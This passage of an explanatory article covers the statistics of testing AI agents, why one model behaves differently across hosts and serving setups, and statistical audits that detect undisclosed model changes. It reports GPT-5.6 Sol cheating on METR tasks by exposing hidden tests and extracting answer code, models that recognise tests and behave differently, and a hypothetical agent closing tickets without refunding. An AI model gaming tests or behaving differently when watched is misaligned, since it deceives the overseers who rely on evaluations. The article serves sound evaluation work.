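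The refund agent is in a better position, because engineers can run many copies at once and a wrong refund is less serious than a crash. Many companies could run 2,995 simulated refunds. But the 99.999% accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues mention for high-stakes autonomous work would take almost 300,000 clean trials, and someone would have to check that each one really was clean.

### Trials that come in groups

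The formula assumes independent trials, but trials within one deployment share a host, a harness and a type of customer. A setting that causes an error in one refund at the hotel chain will therefore probably cause errors in others there too. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of all variation in the results that comes from differences between deployments.

If each group contributes m trials, the variance of the average result is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the trials were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this factor, called the design effect, to Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

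Suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials, 100 in each of ten deployments, and ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 1,000 trials carry as much information as about 168 independent ones. A ρ of 0.05 may look negligible, but it is roughly what results if nine deployments fail on 1% of refunds and the tenth fails on 11%. Other ways of distributing the trials give these results:

| Deployments | Trials in each | Total trials | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.05 |
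|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 168 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 196 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 200 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 513 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 690 |

With ten deployments, the effective sample size cannot exceed 10/0.05, or 200, however many trials the developer runs. Adding deployments helps far more than running more trials in the existing ones. These figures are approximate when failures are rare. Kaur recommends using a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate differ between groups, instead of putting the effective sample size into the zero-failure formula.

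A simpler calculation treats each deployment as one trial. Suppose the developer tests ten deployments thoroughly enough to be sure whether each is good or bad, and all ten are good. The zero-failure formula then gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%, for the share of all deployments that are bad. With only the three deployments at the retailer, the airline and the hotel chain, the limit would be 63%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 deployments, all of them good. These limits also assume that the developer picks the deployments at random, but customers who volunteer for a test may well have the best engineers.

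The size of ρ in real use has to be measured, and the available measurements mostly concern groups of related test questions. Miller (2024) examined benchmarks with such groups in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages roughly tripled the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty. The increase was 88% for MGSM, which poses the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 10% for RACE-H, another reading test.

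Newer work has found even stronger clustering. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 2,400 model answers to 120 prompts and found a ρ of 0.258, which reduced the effective sample size to 407. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance that generates about 45 questions from each rule, ρ was about 0.9, which widened the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. None of these values can be assumed to match the ρ between deployments of a refund agent, but they suggest that testers should measure it before treating trials as independent. The methods for doing so are decades old, and *evalci* (2026) packages them as standalone software, arguing that evaluators lacked convenient tools rather than statistical methods.

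Repeated runs of one request also form a group. If the airline runs 300 requests ten times each, it has 3,000 results but only 300 requests. Miller separates the uncertainty in a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers, and repetition reduces only the randomness part. His worked example assumes that difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. In that case, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The airline therefore needs new requests to learn how the agent handles refunds in general, though it still needs repeats to measure pass^k.

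Published figures don't always make clear whether a trial is a prompt or a single answer. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, which counted four problematic prompts out of 328. The model had answered each prompt five times, but the report didn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were problematic. Readers therefore can't use the published numbers to calculate the failure rate per answer, which is the rate customers experience.

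### When the test differs from the job

More trials reduce the uncertainty that comes from chance, but they don't correct for a test that measures the wrong thing. The agent that fails only on two-card refunds would pass 299 test requests if none of them involved two cards. It would be correct to conclude that the agent fails on fewer than 1% of requests like those tested, but it would fail on 10% of requests in use, because that is the share that are two-card refunds. As Kaur shows, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on failures in use unless there is some reason to believe that the test requests resemble the real ones.

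Kaur also measured how closely two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the benchmarks imitate attackers, while the real queries came from ordinary use. Comparing the benchmarks with real attacks would be fairer, but she knows of no large public collection of them.

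Littlewood and Strigini similarly warned that the reliability of conventional software "will vary considerably from one user to another". They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. Agents that work in several steps add a further problem, because testers sometimes split a long task into stages and start each stage from a state they have prepared. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that these may not be the states an agent reaches by itself. For example, a test that starts a refund agent with the correct order already identified doesn't measure how often the agent would pick the wrong order.

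Faulty answer keys can distort a result in either direction. Engineers look into failures, so they tend to notice a key that rejects correct refunds. A key that accepts wrong refunds is more dangerous when a test records no failures, because nobody has a reason to reread the passes. If the grader catches only half of the wrong refunds, 299 trials with no recorded failures rule out failure rates above about 2% rather than 1%. Published tests contain errors too, as with the τ-bench airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out.

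Agents also pass some tests by finding the right answer in a way the test didn't intend. Anthropic revised its results for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, after an improved detection system found more of these cases. The best score for a single agent fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, the system flagged 11 answers, and eight were still correct when Anthropic reran the problems with the leaked material blocked. This correction was tiny, but the way scorers treat unintended solutions can also change a result completely.

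METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, ran into this when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

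| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same runs. The confidence interval for the standard method ends at 40 hours, well below the other two estimates, because it accounts only for chance variation under one scoring rule, not for the choice of rule. METR doesn't regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It also thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have produced a different rate of cheating. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

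If a retailer counts closed tickets as successes, a refund agent can raise its score by closing tickets without issuing any refunds. Checking the payment records would catch this.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. Developers look for this in the reasoning a model writes out, and sometimes in its internal activity, since a model can suspect a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures from an analysis of the model's internal activity. The model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed only unspoken awareness and about 1% showed awareness that the model put into words.

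Anthropic concluded from this low rate and other evidence that it understood the model's behaviour reasonably well. That judgement is harder to make for later models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than the company's earlier models. The news site Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra also voiced them much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

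A model that recognises a test may not behave better because of it. Anthropic examined this in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal representations linked to test awareness. According to the company's report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of misconduct, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other tests. So the ordinary results may have made the model look somewhat better behaved than it is. But Anthropic also suggests that checking whether it is being tested may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

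These experiments concern misconduct, so they can't be used to estimate a refund agent's error rate. They do weaken the case for treating failure-free test results as a sample of ordinary behaviour. If a model checks identities more carefully whenever a customer seems artificial, testing it with another thousand artificial customers will only repeat the bias. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

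### Testing closer to use

The most direct way to make test tasks representative is to draw them from real traffic. The retailer could take a random sample of last month's refund requests, replay them in a copy of its order system and compare the model's decisions with its clerks'. Two-card refunds would then appear in the test about as often as they do in the shop. Real requests may also contain fewer hints that the model is being tested, though oddities in the copied order system could still reveal it.

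The sampling has to be random for the result to describe average use. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on challenging requests from real use of its products and found that it handled them more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Hard cases allow two models to be compared with fewer tests, but they are weak evidence of how often either fails in typical use. A retailer that wants both the comparison and the failure rate can include extra two-card refunds and then weight them back to their true share of requests. The result still covers only one deployment in one period. Tests on last month's shoe orders don't show how well an agent would apply the airline's fare rules. If the tests replay recorded conversations, the customer also can't respond to a question that the original clerk never asked.

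Many deployers also let an agent pass difficult cases to a person, which changes what the test has to show. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a procedure for testing such agents, using a clinical benchmark as an example. The testers use one set of cases to choose the threshold for letting the agent act alone, freeze it, and then measure performance on 375 held-back cases. Adjusting the threshold after seeing the held-back cases would invalidate the confidence limit. The limit also covers only the cases the agent handled alone. The procedure assumes a success rate for the human reviewers and provides no confidence limit for it.

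A staged rollout replaces simulated customers with real ones while limiting the damage. Suppose the retailer processes 1,000 refunds a day and sends a random 1% to the agent, with a clerk checking each payment before it goes out. After 30 days the retailer has about 300 results, and if all are correct, it can rule out a failure rate above 1%. It then raises the share to 10%, and 30 more clean days lower that limit to about 0.1%. This is far stronger evidence than a simulation of the same size because the customers, tools and host are real. But the rollout takes two months, during which the model or the host may change, and it may miss anything that happens only during the January sales.

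Once the agent handles everything, the retailer can keep checking a random sample. It shouldn't recalculate an ordinary 95% limit every evening and act on the first alarming result, because a good agent will eventually look bad by chance. Sequential methods, such as the cumulative sum chart, allow for repeated looks. The chart keeps a running score that never drops below zero. If it is designed to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, each wrong refund adds ln(0.01/0.001), or about 2.3 points, and each correct one subtracts about 0.009. With the alarm set at 5 points, two wrong refunds aren't enough to trigger it, but three within about 210 checked refunds are.

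If the failure rate jumps to 1%, such a chart will typically raise an alarm within a few hundred checked refunds, which takes less than a day if clerks check every refund and more than a week if they check 50 a day. Monitoring can show that performance has got worse, which no test before release can do. But it can't show the retailer in advance that the agent is safe to release, and it can't recover the money lost before the alarm.

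## Why the same model behaves differently in different places

If the retailer's monitoring shows that wrong refunds have become more common, its engineers still have to find out which layer of the system is at fault. Different companies control the layers, and faults in them look different to the user:

| Layer | Who usually controls it | What can vary | What the user may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
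| Weights | Developer, host | Snapshot, numerical precision | More mistakes, especially in long answers |
| Serving software and hardware | Host | Program that runs the model, prompt formatting, chips | Malformed tool calls, stray characters |
| Routing | Host or routing service | Which servers handle a request | Good and bad conversations under one name |
| Decoding settings | Deployer, host | Temperature, length limits, reasoning effort | Repetitive, shallow or cut-off answers |
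| System prompt and harness | Deployer, developer | Instructions, tools, memory, retries | Forgetfulness, skipped steps, higher bills |
| Customer's tools and data | Deployer | Records, past conversations, software versions | Errors at one company but not another |

### What each layer can change

Lower precision doesn't always make a model worse than its published scores. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* says the company trained the model to run with part of its weights stored at four bits each, and reports all its benchmark results at that precision. A host that serves the model that way is reproducing the tested setup, while one that compresses a model trained for 16 bits to four may be serving a version the developer never tested. Short tests can miss the loss in quality, so the Kimi team's test for hosts includes mathematics problems that require very long answers.

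The inference engine, the program that runs the weights on the chips, can also change the results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Pape and colleagues changed only the engine and kept the weights, prompts, settings, precision and hardware fixed. One reasoning model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. Part of the variation came from default settings that an engineer could correct, and part from rounding differences in the shortcuts that make engines fast. This result covers one model on one test, so it is weak evidence of the typical difference. Readers of published research often can't check which engine was used, because only about 36% of the papers that released no code named their engine.

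Routing determines which of these setups a customer gets. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, compared hosts of openly published models in the last quarter of 2025. Most charged within 5% of the developer's price for popular models, but some were slow on fewer than 0.3% of requests and others on nearly 5%. Hosts also differed in the maximum conversation length they accepted, and some returned an empty reply marked as a success when a request had failed. A refund agent's harness could treat that empty reply as a finished turn and close the ticket. The researchers work for a company that routes requests between hosts, so they have an interest in showing that hosts differ. They didn't measure the quality of the answers.

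Decoding settings, such as temperature, can also differ between hosts. Moonshot made its own service enforce a temperature of 1.0 in thinking mode to prevent the user mistakes described earlier. A customer who moves to another host may lose that protection.

Other studies disagree about how much the harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks: 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models on 642 tasks in three harnesses, and attributes 32% of the variance in results to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the harness. If about half of the runs succeed, even a 0.3% share corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly three percentage points between harnesses, compared with about eight points between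 models.

The disagreement may partly come from the choice of tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of the same models agree across harnesses, with values near 1 meaning close agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce scientific results, but 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark. The second estimate is very uncertain and could be as high as 0.58. A harness can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score, which would matter to the airline if the newly failed tasks were the expensive ones.

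The customer's own software can break an agent that works elsewhere. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, agents in two of the harnesses had a different copy of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) than the grader used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with its own copy, and the grader then crashed. The airline could have the same problem if its test system and its live booking system ran different software.

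### Different answers at temperature zero

Identical requests often get different answers even at a temperature of zero, where a model always chooses the most probable token. This happens because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model adds up huge numbers of terms for every token, and when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one it chooses.

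Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show one such case in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, where the model preferred "know" to "have" by about six percentage points in one run and preferred "have" by 0.01 points in another. They tested four models at temperature zero on two types of GPU, in groups of two or four, with three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). Across these 12 setups, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points at a commonly used 16-bit precision and zero at 32-bit. The competition has only 30 questions, so nine points is fewer than three questions. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point.

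Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel calculations. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) disputes this, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result every time. The article attributes the change to batching, in which a server processes requests from several customers together to use its hardware efficiently. When the batch is small, the software may split each sum among more processor cores so that fewer sit idle, and this changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server at that moment, so a customer can send the same request twice and get different answers.

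To see how often this happens, the lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the calculations with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 responses were identical. These versions were slower. On a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimisation.

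*The Token Not Taken* (2026) applies this explanation to agents and adds that fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens. For the refund agent, most differences would be harmless changes of wording. But each step feeds into the next, so one different word may lead to a different search and eventually a different refund. Identical calculations would prevent this. They wouldn't make the agent more accurate, but they would make a fault much easier to reproduce and therefore to find.

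### August 2025: three bugs in Claude's servers

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the complaints to three separate bugs in the systems that serve the models.

Starting on August 5, the first bug sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that could handle much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to those servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted.

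Misrouting was less common for customers who reached Claude through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Deployers therefore can't assume that the developer's own service is the safest place to run a model.

The second bug began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the replies, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

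The third bug came from an attempt to fix an old one. Anthropic's models calculated token probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler, which translates the model's code for the chip, moved some steps to 32-bit. This mismatch could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had found a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a different fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. This fault appeared only with certain batch sizes, and running debugging tools could make it appear or disappear. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected it in two other models, and reversed the change in stages from September 4.

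Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, spot checks and small trial releases before a change reaches everyone. These checks missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Rare misrouting would also barely change a benchmark score. If 0.8% of a 500-question test went to the wrong servers, the score would fall by less than a point even if all four affected answers went from right to wrong. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints spiked on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load change.

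Anthropic opened its investigation in late August because users kept reporting problems, and it credits their specific examples with helping to isolate the bugs. It corrected the routing on September 4, but the fix did not reach every platform until September 18. It also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation and promised to run more sensitive evaluations continuously on the servers customers use. In its postmortem, Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, and it offered no compensation.

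### Spring 2026: three changes to Claude Code

The next episode happened in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published April 23, 2026, identified three changes to the product. Deployers who called the models through the API with their own harness were unaffected.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Shorter delays, less careful work |
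| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
| System prompt limited the length of replies | April 16 | April 20 | 3% drop in one coding evaluation |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen and the company's tests had shown only slightly worse results at medium. It announced the new default inside the product, but most users didn't change the setting.

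The second change was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost its record of why it had made earlier decisions. It also had to reprocess text that the system would otherwise have stored, which probably explains why users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

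Reviews by people and software, automated tests and employees' own use of the product all missed this bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. Once engineers started looking, they needed over a week to confirm the cause. The length limits had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines of the prompt one at a time.

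Anthropic says it began looking into complaints in early March but couldn't at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that customers instead remember the company initially implying that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, and called a month's wait for an explanation "crummy".

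The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, AI director at the chipmaker AMD. She analyzed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, thanked her for the analysis but replied that one change she had focused on only hid the model's reasoning from view. The postmortem later confirmed causes that fit many of the symptoms she reported. It may not explain all of them, because TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she dated the decline to around February, before the first of the three changes.

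Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had cut quality to save it. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the faults had specific technical causes. Both could be true, since a company under that pressure has more reason to try changes that save time and computation, even if nobody intends to make the product worse. Some of the evidence offered against Anthropic is weak, though. Nolan's article cites tests by the security firm Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks, barely more than the 51% for the much older Opus 4.1.

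On April 23, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, which restored some capacity but wasn't a refund. It restored high effort as the default for most models, with a higher level for Opus 4.7. It also promised to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code, test every system prompt change broadly, and release risky changes gradually. InfoQ records two complaints that these steps don't resolve. One user objected to changing a system prompt after publishing benchmarks that relied on the old one, and another reported that the length instructions were still there after Anthropic said it had removed them.

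### Kimi K2 and its hosts

Anthropic could investigate its own servers, but Moonshot AI could check Kimi K2's hosts only from the outside. Its verifier's tool-call tests date from 2025. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) says the aim was to help customers choose a host by performance as well as price and speed.

The test sends each host the same requests and compares its tool calls with those of Moonshot's own service. Trigger similarity measures whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official model. Suppose the official refund agent and the hotel chain's agent at host B each call a tool in 40 of 100 requests, but only 30 of those requests are the same. Precision, the share of host B's calls that match an official one, is 75%. Recall, the share of official calls that host B reproduces, is also 75%. Trigger similarity is the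 harmonic mean of the two, called F1, which here is 0.75. EvalScope's *k2_verifier*, a version of the test in another evaluation package, gives 0.73 as a rough pass mark for K2 Thinking.

Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that are valid. A call that gives the amount as "forty dollars" is invalid if the tool requires a number. Neither measure shows whether the customer was owed a refund. Moonshot's own service is also the standard for both, and Moonshot competes with the hosts it is testing.

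Even so, an account by an engineer who ran the test shows that the differences could be real and very large. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, and compared it with Moonshot's two official services on about 4,000 requests:

| Service | Tool calls attempted | Invalid calls | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 |
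| Moonshot AI Turbo | 1,301 | 0 | 1,301 |
| vLLM 0.11.0, before repairs | 248 | 30 | 218 |
| vLLM, after repairs | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 |

Three integration mistakes explained most of the shortfall. The first left the prompt without the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The template that turns a conversation into text for the model needed an instruction to add this marker. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only instructions that the template explicitly declared, and Kimi's template hadn't declared this one. The prompt therefore ended after the user's message, and the model often continued the text instead of replying.

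The second mistake was that vLLM converted empty text in earlier messages into a list, which the template then printed into the prompt as code. The third was that vLLM discarded otherwise valid tool calls when it couldn't read their labels. This happened because the model sometimes copied the format of labels from another system that were already in the conversation. Moonshot's own service avoided this by renaming old labels before passing them to the model.

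Correcting the template closed about three quarters of vLLM's gap in valid calls. Trigger similarity reached 84%, but schema accuracy was only 76%. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that appeared in the conversation's history but were no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with its Enforcer component, which lets the model name only the tools in the current request. vLLM had no equivalent. So a host acting in good faith could have run the correct weights at full precision and still produced hundreds of invalid calls that did not occur on Moonshot's service.

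Hosts of other models differed too. In August 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, highlighted how widely their scores varied on a mathematics competition. According to Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Amazon's Bedrock trailed the leading hosts by 6.3 percentage points on difficult science questions and by about 5% on following instructions, and both Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI trailed by about 10% in mathematics. Durner notes that the reported accuracies later rose, which would fit a faulty setup being repaired.

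The vLLM account doesn't rule out deception by commercial hosts. The operator of one routing service wrote on Hacker News that he had removed all third-party hosts because some were "obviously lying" about quantization, though he gave no measurements. A poor score alone can't show whether a host is dishonest or careless, and neither can the statistical tests that detect substituted models.

### Who notices a fault first

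In both Anthropic episodes, users noticed the problems before the company did. They had an advantage because they were running the product on the production servers, with long sessions and unusual requests that no benchmark contained. Users couldn't tell a routing error from a worse model, but Anthropic could once it knew where to look, because it had the logs and the code and could undo one change at a time.

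Hosts of open models have a harder time than Anthropic finding the cause, because they can see their own software but don't always know what the developer intended. The vLLM engineer needed the Kimi team's help to repair the template. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2*, which documents tests of the company's serving software, sorts failed tool calls by whether the likely cause was the parser, the model or the deployment. It has another category for failures that someone has to investigate by hand from the raw requests and replies.

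Programmers also notice faults that a refund customer would miss. A person using Claude Code sees the agent forget its plan and can stop it. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated pipeline, the same drop in quality may stay hidden until several tasks later. Hotel guests are unlikely to report overpayments, so the hotel chain is the first party able to notice them, provided it compares payments with bookings. If it also keeps dated records of the agent's tool calls, as Laurenzo did, it can show host B when the errors began and how the agent's behaviour changed. Host B's engineers then know which of their own changes to examine.

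## Detecting an undisclosed change in the system being served

The hotel chain's records of tool calls can show when its agent began to make mistakes, but only after guests have received wrong refunds. The chain may detect a change earlier by sending test prompts to host B. It can't rely on different answers alone as evidence, because a model's answers vary even when the system hasn't changed. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions at temperature zero to services that host two open models. The replies never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

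Statisticians therefore compare sets of answers. A two-sample test takes one set from the service and one from a reference, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large if both sets came from the same distribution, meaning that each possible answer is as likely from one source as from the other. The test can show whether host B serves the model it advertises if the reference answers come from the published weights. It can also show whether the service has changed since last month, using that month's answers as the reference.

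### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this idea into a practical audit. The tester sends about 25 prompts, ten times each, to both the service and the reference, which gives about 250 answers from each. Two long answers are almost never identical, so counting exact matches would require far more samples. The test instead uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two items are. The kernel that worked best counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token.

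The distance between the service and the reference is then the average similarity of two reference answers, plus the average similarity of two service answers, minus twice the average similarity of a reference answer and a service answer. For example, if two reference answers agree at 24% of positions on average, two answers from host B at 26%, and a reference answer and a host B answer at 18%, the distance is 0.24 + 0.26 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.14. If both sides ran the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

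The distance would rarely be exactly zero even if nothing differed, so the tester also needs the null distribution, the range of distances that chance alone produces. The tester can estimate it by pooling all the answers, shuffling the labels "reference" and "host B" many times, and recalculating the distance after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances reach 0.14, the tester concludes that host B's answers come from a different distribution.

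In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. The differences included lower-precision weights and watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a company hides in generated text. The test had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It always detected a switch to a different model, except between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

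In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then audited 31 Llama endpoints run by nine companies. An endpoint is one model offered by one host, and each audit cost less than $1. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

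These results are too old to help anyone choose a host today. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited hosts, and all of its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and state that they shared nothing with any host before publication. They also released their code and data, so others can check the result.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. When Cai and colleagues repeated the test on quantized versions of smaller models, its statistical power stayed below 20%. If the hotel chain ran this test and host B passed, host B could still have compressed the model.

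### One answer per prompt

A dishonest host may also recognise test queries and treat them differently from ordinary traffic. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore designed a test that sends ordinary requests, each only once.

The tester takes 100 prompts from real conversations, gets one answer to each from the service, and generates 100 answers to each on a local copy of the model. The tester then uses the local copy to score all the answers. At each position in an answer, the local copy ranks every possible token by probability, with rank 1 the most probable. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. An answer made up entirely of the most probable tokens scores 0, and less expected wording scores higher.

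Next, the tester ranks the service's answer by score among the 100 local ones, breaking ties at random. If 30 local answers score lower, its position is 0.30. If both systems run the same model, the 100 positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If compression makes host B's model choose less expected words, too many positions will lie near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the positions depart from an even spread.

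This takes only 100 requests to the service, but it also requires access to the weights and 10,000 answers generated locally. One workstation GPU was enough for the models in the experiments, which had at most 11 billion parameters. A much larger model would need far more hardware, as the Kimi team's verifier did.

Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to a substitute model, and averaged their test's power over that range. For three models compressed to four bits, the averages were 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64, compared with 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63 for model equality testing with the same number of requests. Both tests did badly on models compressed to eight bits, with averages between 0.04 and 0.16. Since false alarms alone would give about 0.05, the hotel chain could hardly rely on either test to detect 8-bit compression.

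On live services, the two tests mostly agreed. Both found clear differences in a Llama model hosted by Nebius and by Novita. They disagreed about a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face. Model equality testing flagged it every time, while the rank-based test flagged it 19% of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Once the researchers put the space back, model equality testing flagged the service 21% of the time.

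### Checking every hour

A host can change its software the day after passing an audit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities from which a model picks its next token to make hourly checks affordable. Some services return the logarithms of these probabilities for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. A single reply then contains many precise numbers, whereas the text alone shows only which token the model picked.

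Their method sends the letter "x" and requests one token. The returned values fluctuate between identical requests, so the tester averages each token's value over several requests before and after a suspected change. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the before and after averages. If one token moves from −1.20 to −1.26 and another from −2.00 to −1.90, the statistic is (0.06 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08. Shuffling the samples, as in model equality testing, shows whether chance could explain a difference of that size. An irrelevant prompt works because further training or compression usually alters weights throughout the model, which shifts the probabilities for almost any input.

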